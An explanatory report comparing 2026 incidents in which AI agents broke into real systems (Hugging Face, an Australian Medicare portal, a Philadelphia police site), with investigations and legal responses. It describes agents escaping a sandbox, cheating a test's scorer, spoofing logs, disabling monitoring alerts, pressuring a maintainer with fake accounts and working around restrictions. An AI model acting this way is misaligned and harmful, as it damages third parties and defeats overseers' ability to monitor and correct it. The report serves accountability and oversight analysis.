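When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in mid-2026, no agency was permanently responsible for investigating such incidents, as there is for airliner crashes. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies whose agents broke in, the victims, and documents that legislators and prosecutors later obtained. Three cases have dates clear enough to compare.

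| | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal breach | False tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 19 June | July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic |
| When the victim learned who was responsible | 20 July | 10 September, by an email that staff read the next day | About two months after the tip |
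| When other authorities heard | By 16 July, from Hugging Face, which did not yet know whose agents they were | 19 September (Prime Minister's office) | The police were the victim |
| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September, from the Prime Minister | 9 October, from Anthropic |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, which OpenAI ran with some of its usual safeguards switched off. They were supposed to have no access to the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before:

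- On 26 May, around the time agents first got onto the internet this way, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching sites it was not allowed to reach.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and noted the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

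OpenAI detected the problem early, but its review and follow-up fell short. Responders noted the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it on 5 July, according to the report. At Boeing, too, the people who could have acted didn't know what others in the company knew, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there was under pressure to keep quiet. OpenAI's fix was also too narrow. It removed the agents' ability to post messages, but they found another way to leave them (Fortune, 2026).

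Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Another internal alert followed on 19 July. The next day the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the intruders.

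ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was over. This is consistent with OpenAI's account that staff knew agents had attacked the company's own systems but did not know they had attacked anyone else's. The victim noticed the attack, though one with weaker security might not have, and so served as the separate channel that catches what a chain lets through in the formal models.

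OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in under any AI law, since the EU and California both define a reportable incident narrowly. The best argument for a duty is based on California's SB 53, which covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. OpenAI's report describes models that tried to alter their outputs or logs to hide that they had cheated. Even if SB 53 applied, OpenAI would have had to report to a state office, not to the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, sooner than SB 53 would have required it to tell the state.

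### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and by 25 July had halted all work with the research model that did most of the damage. In August it said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Under the new rules, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. The most useful change is that staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test carried on because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

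OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is true, engineers improved the system after studying this breach, so it is weak evidence about the next one. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another weakness in October. Agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a 30-minute rule has no effect when no alert arrives.

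### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says they worked without payment.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

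According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Unlike aircraft parts, agents this capable can falsify their own inspection records, so logs are good evidence only if the agents cannot access the system that keeps them. This matters for every rule that relies on logs, including those in the AI Act.

The investigators worked without a fee, which removed one pressure on them, but OpenAI still decided whom to admit, for how long and on what terms. It could also redact the report. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Three people reading for eight hours a day over six days would have had about seven seconds for each message, so they must have relied on samples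 or software for much of the reading.

The choice of dates was a more serious limit. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, but the warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July came earlier. The investigators were also there to understand the agents, not the staff who had decided to let the test continue. Those decisions were the main failure of oversight, and the public has had to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

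METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, The Decoder reports. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. Its proposal would still depend on the companies' consent, whereas the NTSB can investigate an airline without the airline's consent.

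### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent, with the task of researching medical spending, failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to another. It broke into a portal for Medicare statistics run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. The government says that the agent obtained no personal information. Nearly 100 pages of emails and texts, tabled in parliament in November, allow a close reconstruction, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out. (An earlier report quoted the Prime Minister as dating the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents and OpenAI both put it in June.)

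| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) until OpenAI documented it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia (10 September) | At least 29 |
| Until the Prime Minister's office heard (19 September) | 9 |
| Until the public heard (24 September) | 5 |
| Total | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past runs, and Services Australia had not noticed it. OpenAI took about a month to report the breach, and sent the report to an email address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning and nobody opened it until the following afternoon. The agency's security team took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. The government was still not sure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian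 health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

The government's nine-day delay deserves as much attention as OpenAI's month-long one. Services Australia handled the email as an ordinary report of a software weakness, so the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn for more than a week that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. It also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

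Neither OpenAI nor the agency told the public promptly. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, OpenAI had known about it for at least six weeks and the agency for almost two. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

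Australia had no rule that clearly obliged OpenAI to report. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit, which suggests that no such requirement already applied. Australia's existing data breach scheme concerns personal information and binds the organisation that holds it, which here was the victim. Experience with that scheme also suggests that a reporting duty does not by itself ensure prompt reports. An audit covered by iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia, the agency that waited 83 days to hear from OpenAI, had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them.

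A notification deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify the victim within 72 hours of documenting the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before that would have been unaffected, because the deadline would have started only once OpenAI discovered the breach. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agents had done.

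In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for both the access to Australia's Medicare portal and the response. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents.

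### Anthropic's tests and the UK's

OpenAI's competitors had similar problems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The report still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the targets were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

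In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its own investigation in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said that no harm had resulted.

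The institute reran the event and changed one condition at a time, which few of the other reviewers managed to do. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may partly reflect suspicion of the test. Anthropic, which has different interests from the institute, gave the public a second account of the incident in its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

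The case also complicates the argument for government inspectors, because an outside reviewer who tests a dangerous model can cause an incident and then has as much reason as a developer to play it down. The American state laws and the AI Act put the duty to report on developers and providers, so a government tester that causes an incident needs its own reporting duty.

In a smaller incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic included the incident in an October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet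 access for all its internal evaluations.

According to Fortune, the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". No frontier AI law would have shortened the delay, because one spam message causes far less harm than California's law requires, and New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. Yet the same fault could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person, and discovering that through a near miss is less harmful than discovering it after someone has been hurt.

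### California's suit and the federal inquiry

State prosecutors acted before any AI regulator did. A coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and the Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent one on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

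The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on these allegations. In a statement quoted by Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

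Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public knew of about a third of them. The two totals may not count the same things, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. But the larger number emerged only after a legal demand, whereas the Hugging Face, Medicare and Philadelphia cases all came to light because a victim or a developer chose to disclose them. Nobody can therefore say whether the incidents that companies publish are typical of those they don't.

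Bonta is relying on California's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law rather than on SB 53, according to Xinhua's account. These laws don't require the state to show that an incident fits one of SB 53's four definitions. But the civil penalty is small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each user misled by a false statement. The complaint also asks for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders to stop them. A court order is likely to matter more to OpenAI than the penalty, because a judge can enforce it.

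The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a similar approach. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

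Both cases show one way a voluntary statement can become enforceable. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises careful testing but does not do it may be breaking the law, even if no law required the testing. But a company can lower this risk by promising less, as with the frameworks under SB 53.

### Australia's proposed duty to notify

Australia has gone furthest in proposing new rules. On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and mandatory safety and security requirements, and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). Under the plans, the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models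 (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Legislation is due in 2027, so the requirements are not yet binding.

The review also suggested a new crime of failure to prevent harm. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to stop that conduct. Ordinary hacking offences fit these cases badly, because nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break into the portal. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

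A failure-to-prevent offence would give developers a reason to watch their agents more closely, and so might shorten the 54 days that a notification deadline cannot affect. Its effect would depend largely on what courts accept as reasonable steps. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised the more immediate question of where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate the incidents.
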